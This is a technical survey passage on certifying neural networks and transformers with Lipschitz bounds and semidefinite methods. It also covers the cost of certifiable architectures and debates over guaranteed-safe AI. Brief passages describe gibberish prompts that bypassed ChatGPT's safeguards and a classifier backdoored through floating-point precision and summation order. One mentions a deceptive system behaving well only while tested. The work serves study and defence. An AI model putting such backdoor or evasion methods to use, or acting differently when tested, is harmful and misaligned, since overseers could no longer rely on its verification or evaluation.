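A certificate for a whole model would have to follow a change in the text through every block. Ataei defines the sets after layer normalization, over the vectors that one head reads. Beyond the first block, those vectors all depend on the same earlier words, so letting them vary independently allows combinations that no text could produce. The bound remains valid if the sets are large enough, but it also covers those impossible combinations.

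Bounds can also become loose between heads, for example in layer normalization, which averages the squares of a token's 768 centred entries. If a change to the token has length at most r, the squares of its entries add up to at most r², but a method that bounds each entry separately has to let all of them reach almost r at once. Ataei finds that, for this calculation alone, bounding the entries separately overestimates the second-order effect by a factor of 767.

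Ataei proves a general version of this for any method that relaxes one operation at a time, similar to Salman and colleagues' barrier for single neurons. Such a method adds up the worst cases of the separate operations, even though there may be no single input that produces them all. The result applies to the remainder left after subtracting a block's linear approximation from its behaviour. In tests on GPT-2 blocks, the median predicted overestimate of this remainder was 140. At the smallest radii, CROWN's actual overestimate was 1.3 to 2.3 times the prediction.

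For a small change, the remainder is a small part of the total effect, so the complete bound is less loose than these figures suggest. But the sets of possible vectors usually grow from one block to the next, and the remainder grows faster than the linear part. Ataei proposes a relaxation that covers the operations in a block together, as the current one does within a head. Nobody has shown how tight this relaxation would be over many blocks.

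Text length is a more familiar obstacle. On GPT-2, the SDP matrix for one head has 193 rows per token, plus one, so a 10,000-token document would need 1.93 million rows. The measured times grow roughly with the cube of the matrix size. At that rate, certifying one property of one head at one position would take about 5,500 years on Ataei's workstation.

A sparser version avoids most of this growth. It replaces the large matrix with one matrix per token, each with at most 386 rows, so a 10,000-token document would need 10,000 matrices. Ataei shows that the error still shrinks with the square of the radius, but hasn't measured how much accuracy the sparser version loses.

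A simpler certificate that treats scores and values separately is even faster, taking 1.4 seconds for a million tokens once the range of every score is available. On GPT-2, however, its median overestimate was about a fifth of the output's range even at a radius of 0.1%, and shrinking the radius further would barely reduce that fraction.

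## What certifiable architectures cost in capability

Because bounds on ordinary networks are often loose, some researchers train networks whose architecture guarantees a bound. The largest such image classifier, LipNeXt, has 2 billion parameters and classifies 57% of ImageNet photographs correctly, while the best unconstrained classifiers get about 90% right. The loss is proportionally larger for language. A small transformer with a Lipschitz bound of 10 predicted 21% of tokens correctly, compared with 39% for an ordinary one. A version that matched the ordinary model's accuracy had a bound of 10²⁶⁴.

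### A layer that satisfies its own inequality

The SLL layer computes

h(x) = x − 2WT⁻¹relu(Wᵀx + b),

where each column of W holds one neuron's weights and T is a diagonal matrix with a positive entry tᵢ for each neuron. Araujo, Havens and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks*, prove that this layer never increases the distance between two inputs if

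T − WᵀW ⪰ 0.

The proof uses the same ReLU constraint as LipSDP. Let Δv = WᵀΔx be the change in what arrives at the neurons and Δz the change in what leaves them. Expanding the square gives

|Δh|² = |Δx|² − 4·Σ ΔvᵢΔzᵢ/tᵢ + 4|WT⁻¹Δz|².

The condition on T implies that |WT⁻¹Δz|² is at most Σ Δzᵢ²/tᵢ. Therefore

|Δh|² ≤ |Δx|² − 4·Σ Δzᵢ(Δvᵢ − Δzᵢ)/tᵢ.

Each term in the sum is the ReLU's quadratic constraint divided by a positive number, so it can't be negative, and therefore |Δh| is at most |Δx|. The multipliers, 2/tᵢ, are part of the layer's formula, so no solver had to find them.

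A larger T always keeps the guarantee but shrinks the correction, which brings the layer closer to copying its input. The aim is therefore to find a small T quickly. Suppose a layer has two neurons with weights (1, 0) and (1, 1). Then

```
WᵀW  =  [ 1  1 ]
        [ 1  2 ]
```

and adding up each row gives t₁ = 2 and t₂ = 3. The quadratic form of T − WᵀW is then a² − 2ab + b² = (a − b)², which is never negative. SLL adds a trainable positive number qᵢ for each neuron and weights the row sums by their ratios. With r = q₂/q₁, the entries become t₁ = 1 + r and t₂ = 2 + 1/r, and the quadratic form becomes (√r·a − b/√r)². Training can therefore make one entry smaller at the expense of the other without breaking the inequality. In a wider layer, each pair of neurons contributes a square of this kind. Computing T takes little more than one matrix multiplication.

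The guarantee depends on using exactly this formula. The first SLL software added 0.000001 to each qᵢ in a denominator to avoid dividing by zero. If a layer had one neuron and its q had shrunk to 0.000001, this addition would halve T, and the layer would compute x − (4/w)·relu(wx + b). Its slope is −3 where the ReLU is active, so the layer would triple distances there. Kai Hu and his colleagues found the error. After the correction, the largest SLL network's certified accuracy at radius 1 on CIFAR-10 fell from 27.3% to about 21%.

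### Sandwich and orthogonal layers

The Sandwich layer of Wang and Manchester has no copy of the input running past it. It computes

h(x) = √2·AᵀΨ·relu(√2·Ψ⁻¹Bx + b),

where Ψ is a positive diagonal matrix and the Cayley transform supplies matrices A and B with AAᵀ + BBᵀ = I. Using the squares of Ψ's entries as multipliers, one can check that

|Δx|² − |Δh|² = 2·Σ ψᵢ²Δzᵢ(Δvᵢ − Δzᵢ) + |Δx − √2·BᵀΨΔz|².

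The right side is a sum of ReLU constraints and a square, so this layer can't increase distances either. A chain of these layers can represent every network that satisfies the LipSDP inequality.

Wang and Manchester tested the value of this freedom by training small networks to fit a square wave, which jumps between 0 and 1, so a good fit has to be as steep as the bound allows. With a Lipschitz bound of 10, the steepest slope they could find was 94% of the bound for the Sandwich network, 68% for SLL and 65% for orthogonal layers. The unused part of the bound is lost capability, because a steeper network could have fit the jump more closely without breaking its guarantee. For the Sandwich network with a bound of 1, multiplying the layers' gains would have given a norm-product bound of 65.9.

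Orthogonal layers are the simplest case. If WᵀW = I, then choosing T = I makes T − WᵀW zero, so the inequality holds with equality. When W is square, the linear layer Wx + b preserves every distance. Changes to the input therefore don't shrink as they pass through a deep stack of such layers, and the norm-product bound of 1 is exact for the linear parts.

### Whether these networks count as a success for semidefinite methods

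Sandwich layers clearly depend on semidefinite certificates, since their formula comes from factorizing the LipSDP matrix. SLL also needs the matrix inequality, because adding the gains of its two terms would give a one-neuron layer a Lipschitz bound of 1 + 2 = 3, while the ReLU constraint proves a bound of 1. Araujo and colleagues describe their formulas as "analytical solutions" of an SDP. Some earlier layers are solutions of the same inequality, although their inventors found them in other ways.

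Orthogonal networks don't need semidefinite certificates. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin, 2025) shows that if the only fact used about an activation function is that it never increases distances, the LMI splits into one small SDP per layer. The best solution of each SDP is the square of the weight matrix's largest gain, which gives the norm-product bound again. LipSDP improves on that bound by also using the fact that the activation never falls when its input rises. That fact doesn't apply to LipNeXt, which combines orthogonal matrices with absolute values, because an absolute value can fall when its input rises.

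The largest network with a built-in guarantee is therefore evidence for certifiable architectures, not for semidefinite programming. SDP-based layers also have no clear advantage in accuracy. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reproduces a comparison of seven layer designs in one type of network, trained on CIFAR-10 with extra computer-generated images. Certified accuracy at radius 36/255 ranged from 76.4% to 78.3%, and SLL, an SDP-based design, was near the bottom at 76.8%.

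### Image classifiers with up to two billion parameters

Parameter counts are a poor guide to how well these classifiers perform. Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, shows this best:

| Network | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy, radius 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLL, extra large | 1.1 billion | 32.1% | 23.2% |
| Sandwich | 39 million | 33.4% | 24.7% |
| LiResNet | 83 million | 40.9% | 26.2% |
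| BRONet | 75 million | 41.2% | 29.0% |
| LipNeXt, small | 64 million | 42.5% | 32.0% |
| LipNeXt, large | 256 million | 45.5% | 35.0% |

The Sandwich network beat an SLL network 28 times its size. The SLL figures may also be too high, because they predate the software correction. Part of SLL's problem is that even its smallest version here has 167 million parameters. Making it more than six times larger added only 5.5 points of clean accuracy.

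LipNeXt is designed to grow without such waste. It omits attention, which has no simple Lipschitz bound, and replaces convolutions with a simpler operation. A convolution that averages two neighbouring pixels turns an alternating pattern of 1 and −1 into zeros, so it erases some differences between images. Hu and colleagues prove that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around edges preserves all distances only if it shifts the image by some number of pixels, with or without flipping its sign.

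LipNeXt therefore just moves parts of its data between image positions. In each block, an orthogonal matrix mixes the channels, which are the numbers stored at each position. The network then shifts a sixteenth of the channels one position up, and a sixteenth each down, left and right, leaving the rest in place. It undoes the mixing, applies a second orthogonal matrix and takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels. Information moves only one position per block, but removing the shifts lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 85.0% to 62.2%. Shifting every channel also lowered it, to 79.0%.

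To keep the matrices orthogonal during training, the optimizer multiplies each one by a small rotation instead of adding a correction to it. A few matrix multiplications approximate the rotation closely enough, and a step that needs more computation removes the accumulated error once per pass through the data. This makes training fast. A 1-billion-parameter LipNeXt took 8.9 minutes per pass through ImageNet on eight H100 chips, while BRONet took 10.5 minutes with 86 million parameters.

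The results on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, were as follows. Hu and colleagues trained a separate LipNeXt for each radius.

| Network | Parameters | Clean, trained for radius 36/255 | Certified at 36/255 | Clean, trained for radius 1 | Certified at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 45.6% | 35.0% | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| BRONet | 86 million | 49.3% | 37.6% | — | — |
| BRONet with generated images | 86 million | 52.3% | 40.7% | — | — |
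| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 55.9% | 40.3% | 40.2% | 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0% | 41.2% | 41.0% | 22.4% |

The radii are small. A change of 36/255 spread evenly over a photograph of the usual size alters each colour value by about a tenth of a brightness step.

Even so, the loss of accuracy is large. The best unconstrained classifiers have reached about 90% on ImageNet since the early 2020s, though usually after training on far more images than ImageNet contains. A fairer comparison is ResNet-50, a standard network from 2015 with 25 million parameters, which reaches about 76% when trained only on ImageNet. LipNeXt has about 80 times as many parameters and scores 19 points lower.

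Doubling LipNeXt from 1 to 2 billion parameters added about one point to each of its four scores. Reaching a trillion parameters would take nine more doublings. If each added as much as the last, LipNeXt would reach about 67% clean accuracy and 49% certified accuracy at the smaller radius. Its clean accuracy would still be below ResNet-50's. This extrapolation from one doubling is very rough and may be too pessimistic. On a 400-class subset of ImageNet, four successive doublings from 64 million to 1 billion parameters added an average of 2.8 points of clean accuracy and 1.8 points of certified accuracy, with no sign of slowing. Those doublings made the network wider, whereas making it deeper stopped helping at around 64 layers.

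Certifiable models may be limited by a lack of data as much as by a lack of parameters. Training on generated images raised BRONet's certified accuracy to within half a point of that of a LipNeXt model 23 times its size, which was trained without them. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, making LipNeXt bigger eventually lowered its certified accuracy, but this stopped happening when Hu and colleagues added generated images to its training data.

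These networks are less accurate, but certifying an answer takes only one ordinary run of the network. The tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the least computationally demanding way known to get such a guarantee by design. On four GPUs, the largest SLL network processed the whole Tiny-ImageNet validation set in 8 seconds, while a method that computes local bounds took 41 minutes. Randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote, needs thousands of runs per image and gives a guarantee that holds only with high probability.

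### Transformers with an enforced Lipschitz bound

*Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) keeps attention but changes the parts of the transformer that prevent a bound. An ordinary transformer block adds its output to its input. If the block just copied its input, this sum would double any change to the input, and each further block like it would double the change again. The paper replaces the sum with a weighted average that gives the block's output a weight of only 1/N in a network with N layers.

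They also removed layer normalization and made attention less sensitive by dividing its scores by a larger number. With that change, attention has a Lipschitz bound of 1 as long as no token's vector has a typical entry larger than 1. After every training step, they limited the gain of each weight matrix. Lowering this limit lowers the bound for the whole model but also reduces how much the model can learn.

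Their largest models had 145 million parameters and were trained on internet text. The baseline is a heavily tuned version of GPT-2. Accuracy is the share of tokens for which the model's top prediction was correct.

| Model | Limit on each matrix's gain | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | None | None | 0.7 billion | 39.4% |
| Constrained | 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% |
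| Constrained | 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% |
| Constrained | 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% |

The difference between 21% and 39% is larger than it may look, because many tokens are easy to guess. Based on its loss, the model with a bound of 10 was as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 156 equally likely tokens, compared with 27 for the ordinary transformer.

A bound of 10²⁶⁴ guarantees nothing useful. Under it, changing an input by one part in ten million, about the rounding error of single precision, could in principle change the output by 10²⁵⁷. Much of the bound's size probably comes from a loose proof rather than a sensitive model. Across 393,000 tokens, the largest activation Newhouse and colleagues saw in this model was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary transformer.

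The proof is loose because it combines separate worst cases. The bound on attention depends on how large its inputs can get, so the proof must first bound their size at every layer. When matrices may have gains above 1, that bound grows with depth, and so does the bound on attention. Newhouse and colleagues left tighter methods such as LipSDP to later work. On the random 70-layer networks that Xu and Sivaranjani tested, the full SDP improved on the norm-product bound by more than eleven orders of magnitude. An improvement of that size would still leave this transformer with a bound above 10²⁵⁰.

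Smaller models did much better. A three-layer transformer with about 2 million parameters, trained on Shakespeare's works, reached 60% accuracy with a bound below 2. Its loss was lower than that of an ordinary six-layer transformer, although the ordinary one may not have been carefully tuned.

Weaker constraints on weights have also reached frontier scale. Newhouse and colleagues point to MuonClip, an optimizer that Moonshot AI used to train a trillion-parameter model. It limits the query and key weights in attention so that scores don't grow out of control. This keeps training stable but doesn't bound the model as a whole. Its use shows that developers will accept limits on weights when these help with training. The enforced bounds also helped with stability. The 145-million-parameter models trained stably without layer normalization, while the same architecture without the limits failed.

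### Models that read a sequence one step at a time

Recurrent networks and state-space models avoid attention by carrying a state of fixed size from one token to the next. A bound on their gain can hold for text of any length. Take a model with a single number as its state, where

next s = 0.99s + 0.01x.

Its gain is 1 however many inputs it processes. Recurrent equilibrium networks, which Max Revay, Ruigang Wang and Ian Manchester developed, extend this kind of guarantee to nonlinear recurrent models by building a matrix inequality into the weights. But Wang and Manchester wrote in 2023 that such approaches don't scale to large deep networks.

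A bounded gain also limits what the model can remember. In the example, changing one input by 1 changes the state by 0.01 at first and by less than a millionth after 1,000 steps. More generally, the gain is calculated from sums of squared changes over time. If changing one token by one unit must change the output by one unit at each of n later steps, the squared output changes add up to n, so the incremental gain must be at least √n. A story may depend throughout on a name in its first sentence. If changing that name by one unit must change each of 10,000 later predictions by one unit, the gain must be at least 100.

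This limit applies to any sequence model, including a transformer, whose certificate measures signals in this way. Newhouse and colleagues avoid it by measuring the largest change at any one position instead of the sum over all positions. One token can then affect every later prediction without raising the bound. But the small-gain argument for feedback loops needs the same measure throughout, so engineers can't insert such a bound directly into a certificate based on sums of squares.

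### Where the lost accuracy goes

The accuracy gap could come from the Lipschitz constraint, from training to resist attacks, or from how little computing power and data these networks have received. For images, training to resist attacks accounts for much of the gap. The two 2-billion-parameter LipNeXt models have the same architecture and the same Lipschitz bound of 1. The one trained to resist changes of size 36/255 has a clean accuracy of 57%, and the one trained to resist changes of size 1 has 41%. The 16-point difference therefore comes from training to resist larger changes.

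A classifier with a Lipschitz bound of 1 can still give the right answers. Dividing all of a network's scores by 32 turns a bound of 32 into a bound of 1 without changing any answer, but it does change how training responds to the scores. Suppose an image lies 0.1 from the nearest point where the answer changes. With a bound of 1, the right class's score can exceed the next highest by at most 0.1 × √2 ≈ 0.14, which softmax converts into 53.5% confidence when there are two classes. The training loss is then close to what it would be at 50% confidence. With a bound of 32, the gap can reach 4.5 and the confidence 99%.

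*LiST* (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026) found that a network trained with a bound of 1 was much less accurate than one trained with a bound of 32. The paper's method raises the bound during training when the network is underconfident and lowers it when the network is overconfident. The bound settled at the same value from four starting points. Rescaling the scores after training doesn't change the certified radius, because the margin and the bound change by the same factor.

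Small networks can often meet a moderate bound without losing accuracy. Wang and Manchester found that most of their constrained networks were more accurate on clean CIFAR images than an ordinary convolutional network, as long as the bound wasn't too low. Newhouse and colleagues trained two simple classifiers to the same 45% accuracy on CIFAR-10, one with a bound of 15.2 and the other with a bound of 7,619, so most of the higher bound was unnecessary for that accuracy.

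Low investment also explains part of the capability gap. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at radius 36/255 rose from 58.4% for a 2021 method to 73.2% for LipNeXt, and to 81.7% with a larger LipNeXt and generated images. Clean accuracy rose from 77.0% to 92.7% over the same period, so the gains in certified accuracy didn't come just from sacrificing clean accuracy. Mangal and colleagues cite several studies that find robust models need more capacity than ordinary ones, which would make robust models look especially bad in small experiments.

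These results took very little computing power by frontier standards. If we assume the 2-billion-parameter LipNeXt trained for 500 passes through ImageNet, the run took about 1,200 H100-hours. Even at the chips' top speed, that is around 4 × 10²¹ operations, less than 1/20,000 of a 10²⁶-operation training run.

For language, the constraint seems to explain more of the lost accuracy. Newhouse and colleagues trained their transformers with the ordinary next-token objective, not to resist attacks. The model with a bound of 10 trained on as much text as the baseline, but its accuracy was 18 points lower. Part of that loss may again come from scores that are too small to express confidence. Their results on internet text include no bounds between 10 and 10¹⁰⁰, so they don't show how much accuracy a bound of 1,000 or a million would allow.

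Researchers could separate these causes by training LipNeXt at several sizes with a target radius of almost zero, alongside unconstrained networks with the same data and computing power. If the accuracies matched, the constraint would have little effect on accuracy, and the aim of robustness would explain the rest of the gap. If LipNeXt stayed behind by the same amount at every size, the constraint would be the cause, and putting more resources into the same design wouldn't close the gap. If the gap shrank with each doubling in size, that would suggest insufficient scale was the cause.

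The same test for language would fix the Lipschitz bound at, say, 1,000 and compare how fast the loss falls as models grow. If a constrained transformer needs a fixed multiple of the usual training to reach a given loss, a developer can make up the difference with more compute, but if its loss levels off early, no amount of compute will be enough. The only measurement of that multiple so far is rough. Newhouse and colleagues' transformer with a bound of 10²⁶⁴ needed four times as many tokens as the baseline to reach the same loss, but they had also removed some of the baseline's unrelated speed-ups from it.

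## What a certificate on a frontier model would guarantee

A tight semidefinite certificate for a frontier model would prove a limit on how much the model's output can vary, but it wouldn't show that the output is true or harmless. The limit might not hold for the model people use, because the proof assumes exact arithmetic and computers round numbers. Several verifiers have wrongly certified networks for this reason.

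### What each kind of certificate would mean

A language model gives every possible next token a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The gap between two scores is the logarithm of the ratio between the two tokens' probabilities. A Lipschitz bound therefore limits how quickly the odds between any two tokens can shift as the input changes. For an agent that outputs a physical quantity, such as a motor's torque, a gain bound limits that quantity relative to the measurements the agent receives.

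A bound on the range of outputs could rule out a particular action over a set of inputs. For example, a developer might prove that the token that starts a "delete file" command always scores at least 7 below the token that starts a request for the user's permission. The model would then be at least 1,000 times as likely to ask as to delete. But the proof wouldn't cover a script that the model wrote to delete the file, because the developer has to express each harm as a limit on particular numbers.

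Proving that a loop is stable requires equations for everything around the model. The certificate of Wang and colleagues assumes that the machine follows known linear equations. It also assumes that the unmodelled component satisfies its quadratic constraint, reacts only to inputs it has already received, and returns zero when it receives zero. In their docking example, the certificate would no longer apply if wear raised the error in the thrusters' force from the assumed 5% to 10%. Nobody has such equations for the surroundings of an agent that sends emails and writes software.

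### A stable answer can be wrong

Take a model with a Lipschitz bound of 1 that answers a yes-or-no question with a margin of 0.5. Its answer stays the same for any input change smaller than the margin divided by √2 times the bound:

0.5/√2 ≈ 0.35.

If the bound of 1 applies to the difference between the two scores, as in Hu and colleagues' rule, the radius is 0.5.

Now suppose the question is whether two medicines are safe to take together, and the model outputs "yes" when the combination is dangerous. The certificate then proves that the model outputs the same wrong answer throughout the region.

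In *Position*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) criticize how researchers present certified robustness. Their main objection is that wrong answers can also have a certified radius, as can inputs that an attacker has already altered. As an extreme case, they describe a classifier that gives every input the same answer, so every input is certifiable even though most answers are wrong. They also warn that attackers can use certificates to learn where not to search, so only trusted people should see them.

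The certificate also covers only which answer scores highest. If the model samples its answer from its probabilities, it outputs "yes" 62% of the time at a margin of 0.5. An input change of size 0.1 could move that figure anywhere between 59% and 66%.

Longer answers are more fragile. If the model always picks the highest-scoring token, a changed prompt is guaranteed to give the same text only if the change is within the certified radius at every token, so the smallest radius applies to the whole answer. A single near tie between the top two tokens, with a margin of 0.01, would cut that radius to 0.007.

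### Small changes in text

A radius of 0.35 is of little use for text, because people change prompts by whole tokens. Suppose the model with a bound of 1 takes input vectors of length about 28, like GPT-2's normalized vectors. Two perpendicular token vectors are then about 39 apart. Certifying the answer against swapping one token for the other would require a margin of about 55, or odds of around 10²⁴ to one.

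A larger radius wouldn't solve the problem, because the distance between two prompts doesn't measure how much their meanings differ. Changing "safe" to "unsafe" in the question about medicines reverses the right answer, while a paraphrase that changes every word may leave it the same. If a certified region contained both the original question and its reversal, the certificate would prove that the model gets one of them wrong. Adding a word also changes the length of the input, so the new prompt is outside the original ball whatever the radius.

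Mangal and colleagues accept that nobody can formalize similarity of meaning. They describe attacks that change a sentiment classifier's output by swapping synonyms, and a string of gibberish that bypassed ChatGPT's safety training. They still defend robustness to small numerical changes as a minimal requirement. That defence is strongest for sound and images, where attackers can make such changes. In one of their examples, an altered recording sounds to people like "What is the time?", but a speech recognizer transcribes it as "Cancel my meeting". Frontier models that accept images or audio could benefit from certificates for those inputs even if their text inputs remain uncertified.

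### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues make a much more ambitious proposal in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They want three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects
- a verifier, which produces a proof that the AI meets the specification, given the world model

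The guarantee could be a proof that covers all inputs or an upper bound on the probability of harm. If neither is available, it could be an estimate of that bound that becomes reliable as computation increases.

They argue that testing can't provide enough confidence. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. A deceptive system might also recognize a test and behave well only until it ends. They compare AI to bridge building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of engineering later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

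A certificate for a feedback loop is a small example of their scheme. The machine's equations are the world model, the limit on the gain is the specification, and the LMI check is the verifier. For a general-purpose agent, a semidefinite method could supply at most part of the verifier, and someone would still have to write the world model and the specification.

The critics concentrate on those components. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the maintainer of Hypothesis, a widely used software-testing tool, objects that a world model only replaces the question of whether the AI is safe with the question of whether the world model is accurate. The speaker's main example is a proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro that DNA synthesis machines should prove each sequence safe for humans. Such a proof would require far more knowledge of biology than anyone has. Even if the biological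 laws were known perfectly, it would require detailed measurements of the people at risk. The speaker adds that a model with a few billion parameters is already far too large for verification tools.

The speaker in *Provably Safe AI*, a supporter, answers the point about size by describing a program that analyzes a network trained to add numbers and writes Python code that does the same job. A proof in Dafny, a language for verified software, then shows that the code adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training set. The speaker calls this a toy example, and argues that artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, as medicines without such bounds are.

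The addition example avoids the problem of network size by replacing the network with a short program. This works because addition has an exact definition. Advice on a medical or political question has no such definition, so the objection about specifications still stands.

### What ARIA now aims to verify

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has backed related ideas with £59 million through its Safeguarded AI programme, which began in mid-2024 with Dalrymple as its first director. The original plan was to show that frontier AI could work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies the AI's actions.

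ARIA has since cancelled the strand of the programme that would have trained specialized AI for this work. In the agency's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that frontier models were improving so fast that they would probably acquire the necessary abilities anyway. *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's May 2026 thesis by its current director, Nora Ammann, reports that the £18 million set aside for that strand went to software tools instead. Ammann also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before.

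ARIA now wants fleets of AI agents to produce software, hardware designs and control systems together with proofs that they are correct. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, eight cybersecurity projects share £22 million. Their targets range from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. In most of this work, the frontier model writes the proof and a small trusted program checks it, so nobody has to certify the frontier model.

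The thesis does include some neural networks among the systems to verify, such as a power grid controller. For these, ARIA is interested in training a second network to act as the certificate. The second network might compute an energy-like quantity that must keep falling if the grid is stable. As with semidefinite certificates, checking this quantity takes much less computation than finding it.

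Ammann also raises a practical problem with any certificate on a frontier model. A regulator who receives a proof needs some way to know that it describes the system in use. Customers who use a model over the internet can't inspect its weights, which the developer may replace at any time.

### A proved property as one premise

A modest certificate can still contribute to a larger safety argument. For example, a Lipschitz bound can extend the results of a finite set of tests to the inputs between those tested.

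Suppose a model takes a pressure reading from 0 to 100 and outputs how far to open a valve, which must never open beyond 10 units. Engineers test the model at 0.5, 1.5 and so on up to 99.5, so every possible reading lies within 0.5 of a tested one. If a certificate proves a Lipschitz bound of 1 and no tested output exceeds 9, then no output can exceed 9.5, so the hundred tests and the certificate together prove that the valve stays within its limit for every reading.

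Once someone has checked the answer at the centre of a region, the certificate extends that check to the rest of the region. This partly answers the objection that a certified answer may be wrong.

The method works only for a small number of inputs. With four gauges, the same spacing takes 100 million tests, and a reading can be as far as 1 from the nearest tested one, so the proved limit rises to 10. With the 768 numbers in one of GPT-2's token vectors, that spacing would take 100⁷⁶⁸ tests.

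Dalrymple and colleagues describe how engineers combine such pieces using fault trees, diagrams that trace a failure back to its possible causes. If an accident requires two safeguards to fail, and each fails independently once in 1,000 uses, the accident happens once in a million uses. If a large model is treated as an uncertain block, a limit on its gain could remove one cause from the tree. Engineers would still need evidence about the sensors and valves, and about whether the safeguards fail independently.

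Mangal and colleagues point to formal analyses of machines that steer by camera, in which a more robust vision model improved the provable safety of the whole system. This benefit depends on a specification for the machine. A certificate for a chatbot can't support a comparable safety argument until someone specifies what the chatbot's answers must never do.

### Rounding in the deployed model

Even a valid proof may not apply to the model as it runs, because the chip rounds its arithmetic. One common 16-bit format, bfloat16, keeps eight significant binary digits. Between 256 and 512 it can represent only even whole numbers, so 256 + 1 rounds to 256. In an 8-bit format with four significant binary digits, 16 + 1 rounds to 16. Chips often add numbers in a longer format, but they still round when they store the result in a shorter one.

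Rounding can break a Lipschitz bound. In exact arithmetic, the function x + 256 has a Lipschitz constant of 1. In bfloat16, raising x from 0.996 to 1.008 raises the result from 256 to 258, about 170 times the change in x.

*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) deals with this by keeping the exact network's Lipschitz constant and separately bounding how far rounding can move the outputs. Suppose both scores in the example with a margin of 0.5 lie between 16 and 32. Storing them in bfloat16 can move each by up to 0.0625, so the exact margin may be only 0.375. The stored scores stay in the right order after the input changes if the exact margin remains above 0.125. The margin can therefore shrink by only 0.25, so the certified radius falls from 0.35 to 0.18. Rounding inside the network would reduce the radius further.

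In tests on dense networks, the paper's method lost relatively few of the certificates that hold in exact arithmetic. A frontier model performs many more operations in which rounding errors can build up, often in lower-precision number formats.

Attackers can exploit the difference between exact and rounded arithmetic. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) dimmed images until a verifier could barely certify them, then found images within the certified region that the network classified differently by making random changes of about two ten-millionths to each colour value.

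Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, hid a backdoor in a digit classifier. The backdoor relies on a neuron that computes a sum such as 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which is 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic. One version was 98.11% accurate in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit. A second backdoor depended on the order in which the computer adds numbers. On one GPU setup, accuracy was 0.11% when the network processed images one at a time and 98.11% when it processed ten at once.

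In tests, all ten configurations of well-known verifiers missed the precision backdoor and the hardest of the order-based backdoors. None of these verifiers solves SDPs, but an SDP would have the same weakness because the LMI contains the network's weights and no information about the order of addition.

Errors in the certifier can be just as serious. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler and colleagues found exploitable flaws in the code for GloRo, a method for training certifiable classifiers. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of the test digits at a radius of 1.58, although attacks succeeded within that radius.

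Another danger is stopping the power method too early. This common way to estimate a matrix's largest gain approaches the true value from below, so an early stop gives a number that is too small. If the estimate were 5% too low in each of 92 layers, the norm-product bound would be about 112 times too small and the certified radius 112 times too large. Gram iteration avoids this problem because it approaches the value from above. A related concern is that LipNeXt is trained in low precision, and rounding could break the orthogonality its guarantee depends on.

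Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement certifier in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) and used Dafny to prove its code correct. The proof rules out rounding errors in the final robustness check, but some other floating-point problems remain.

Integer arithmetic could remove the dependence on summation order, because a 32-bit integer can hold the exact sum of up to about 131,000 products of 8-bit integers. An 8-bit integer model could therefore be easier to certify than a 16-bit floating-point one. The proof would still have to cover the rounding between layers, which makes the integer model a different function from the original.

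### Turning a solver's answer into a proof

*Guaranteed Accuracy for Conic Programming Problems in Vector Lattices* (2007) notes that SDP solvers generally return matrices with a cluster of slightly negative eigenvalues, so the matrices are not positive semidefinite. The diagonal repair that keeps first-order bounds valid also fixes this, but it must use a rigorous lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue.

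For an exact proof, a program can convert the solver's numbers to fractions and check them without rounding. *Certifying the Rydberg-exposure limit of a globally driven controlled-Z gate* (2026) does this to prove a limit on a quantum computing operation. Its checker verified 9,180 equations and 2,665 matrix blocks exactly. Of the blocks, 332 were zero. For each of the other 2,333, floating-point software computed an approximate factorization, and the checker used exact arithmetic to prove that the error was too small to matter.

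This approach needs some slack in the inequality. Kolmogorov, Naldi and Zapata (2024), in *Certifying solutions of degenerate semidefinite programs*, study LMIs whose only solutions are irrational. For example, the two conditions

```
[ 1  x ]             [ x   1  ]
[      ]  ⪰  0  and  [        ]  ⪰  0
[ x  2 ]             [ 1  x/2 ]
```

require x² to be at most 2 and at least 2, so x must be √2 and no fraction will do. Lipschitz certificates can usually avoid this problem by accepting a slightly higher bound.

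This last step is still necessary with a formally verified solver. *Formally Verified Semidefinite Programming* (2026) presents a solver with a machine-checked proof, produced with help from Anthropic's model Claude, that the remaining errors in its output are below a chosen tolerance. The output is therefore approximately right, and someone still has to convert it into an exact certificate.

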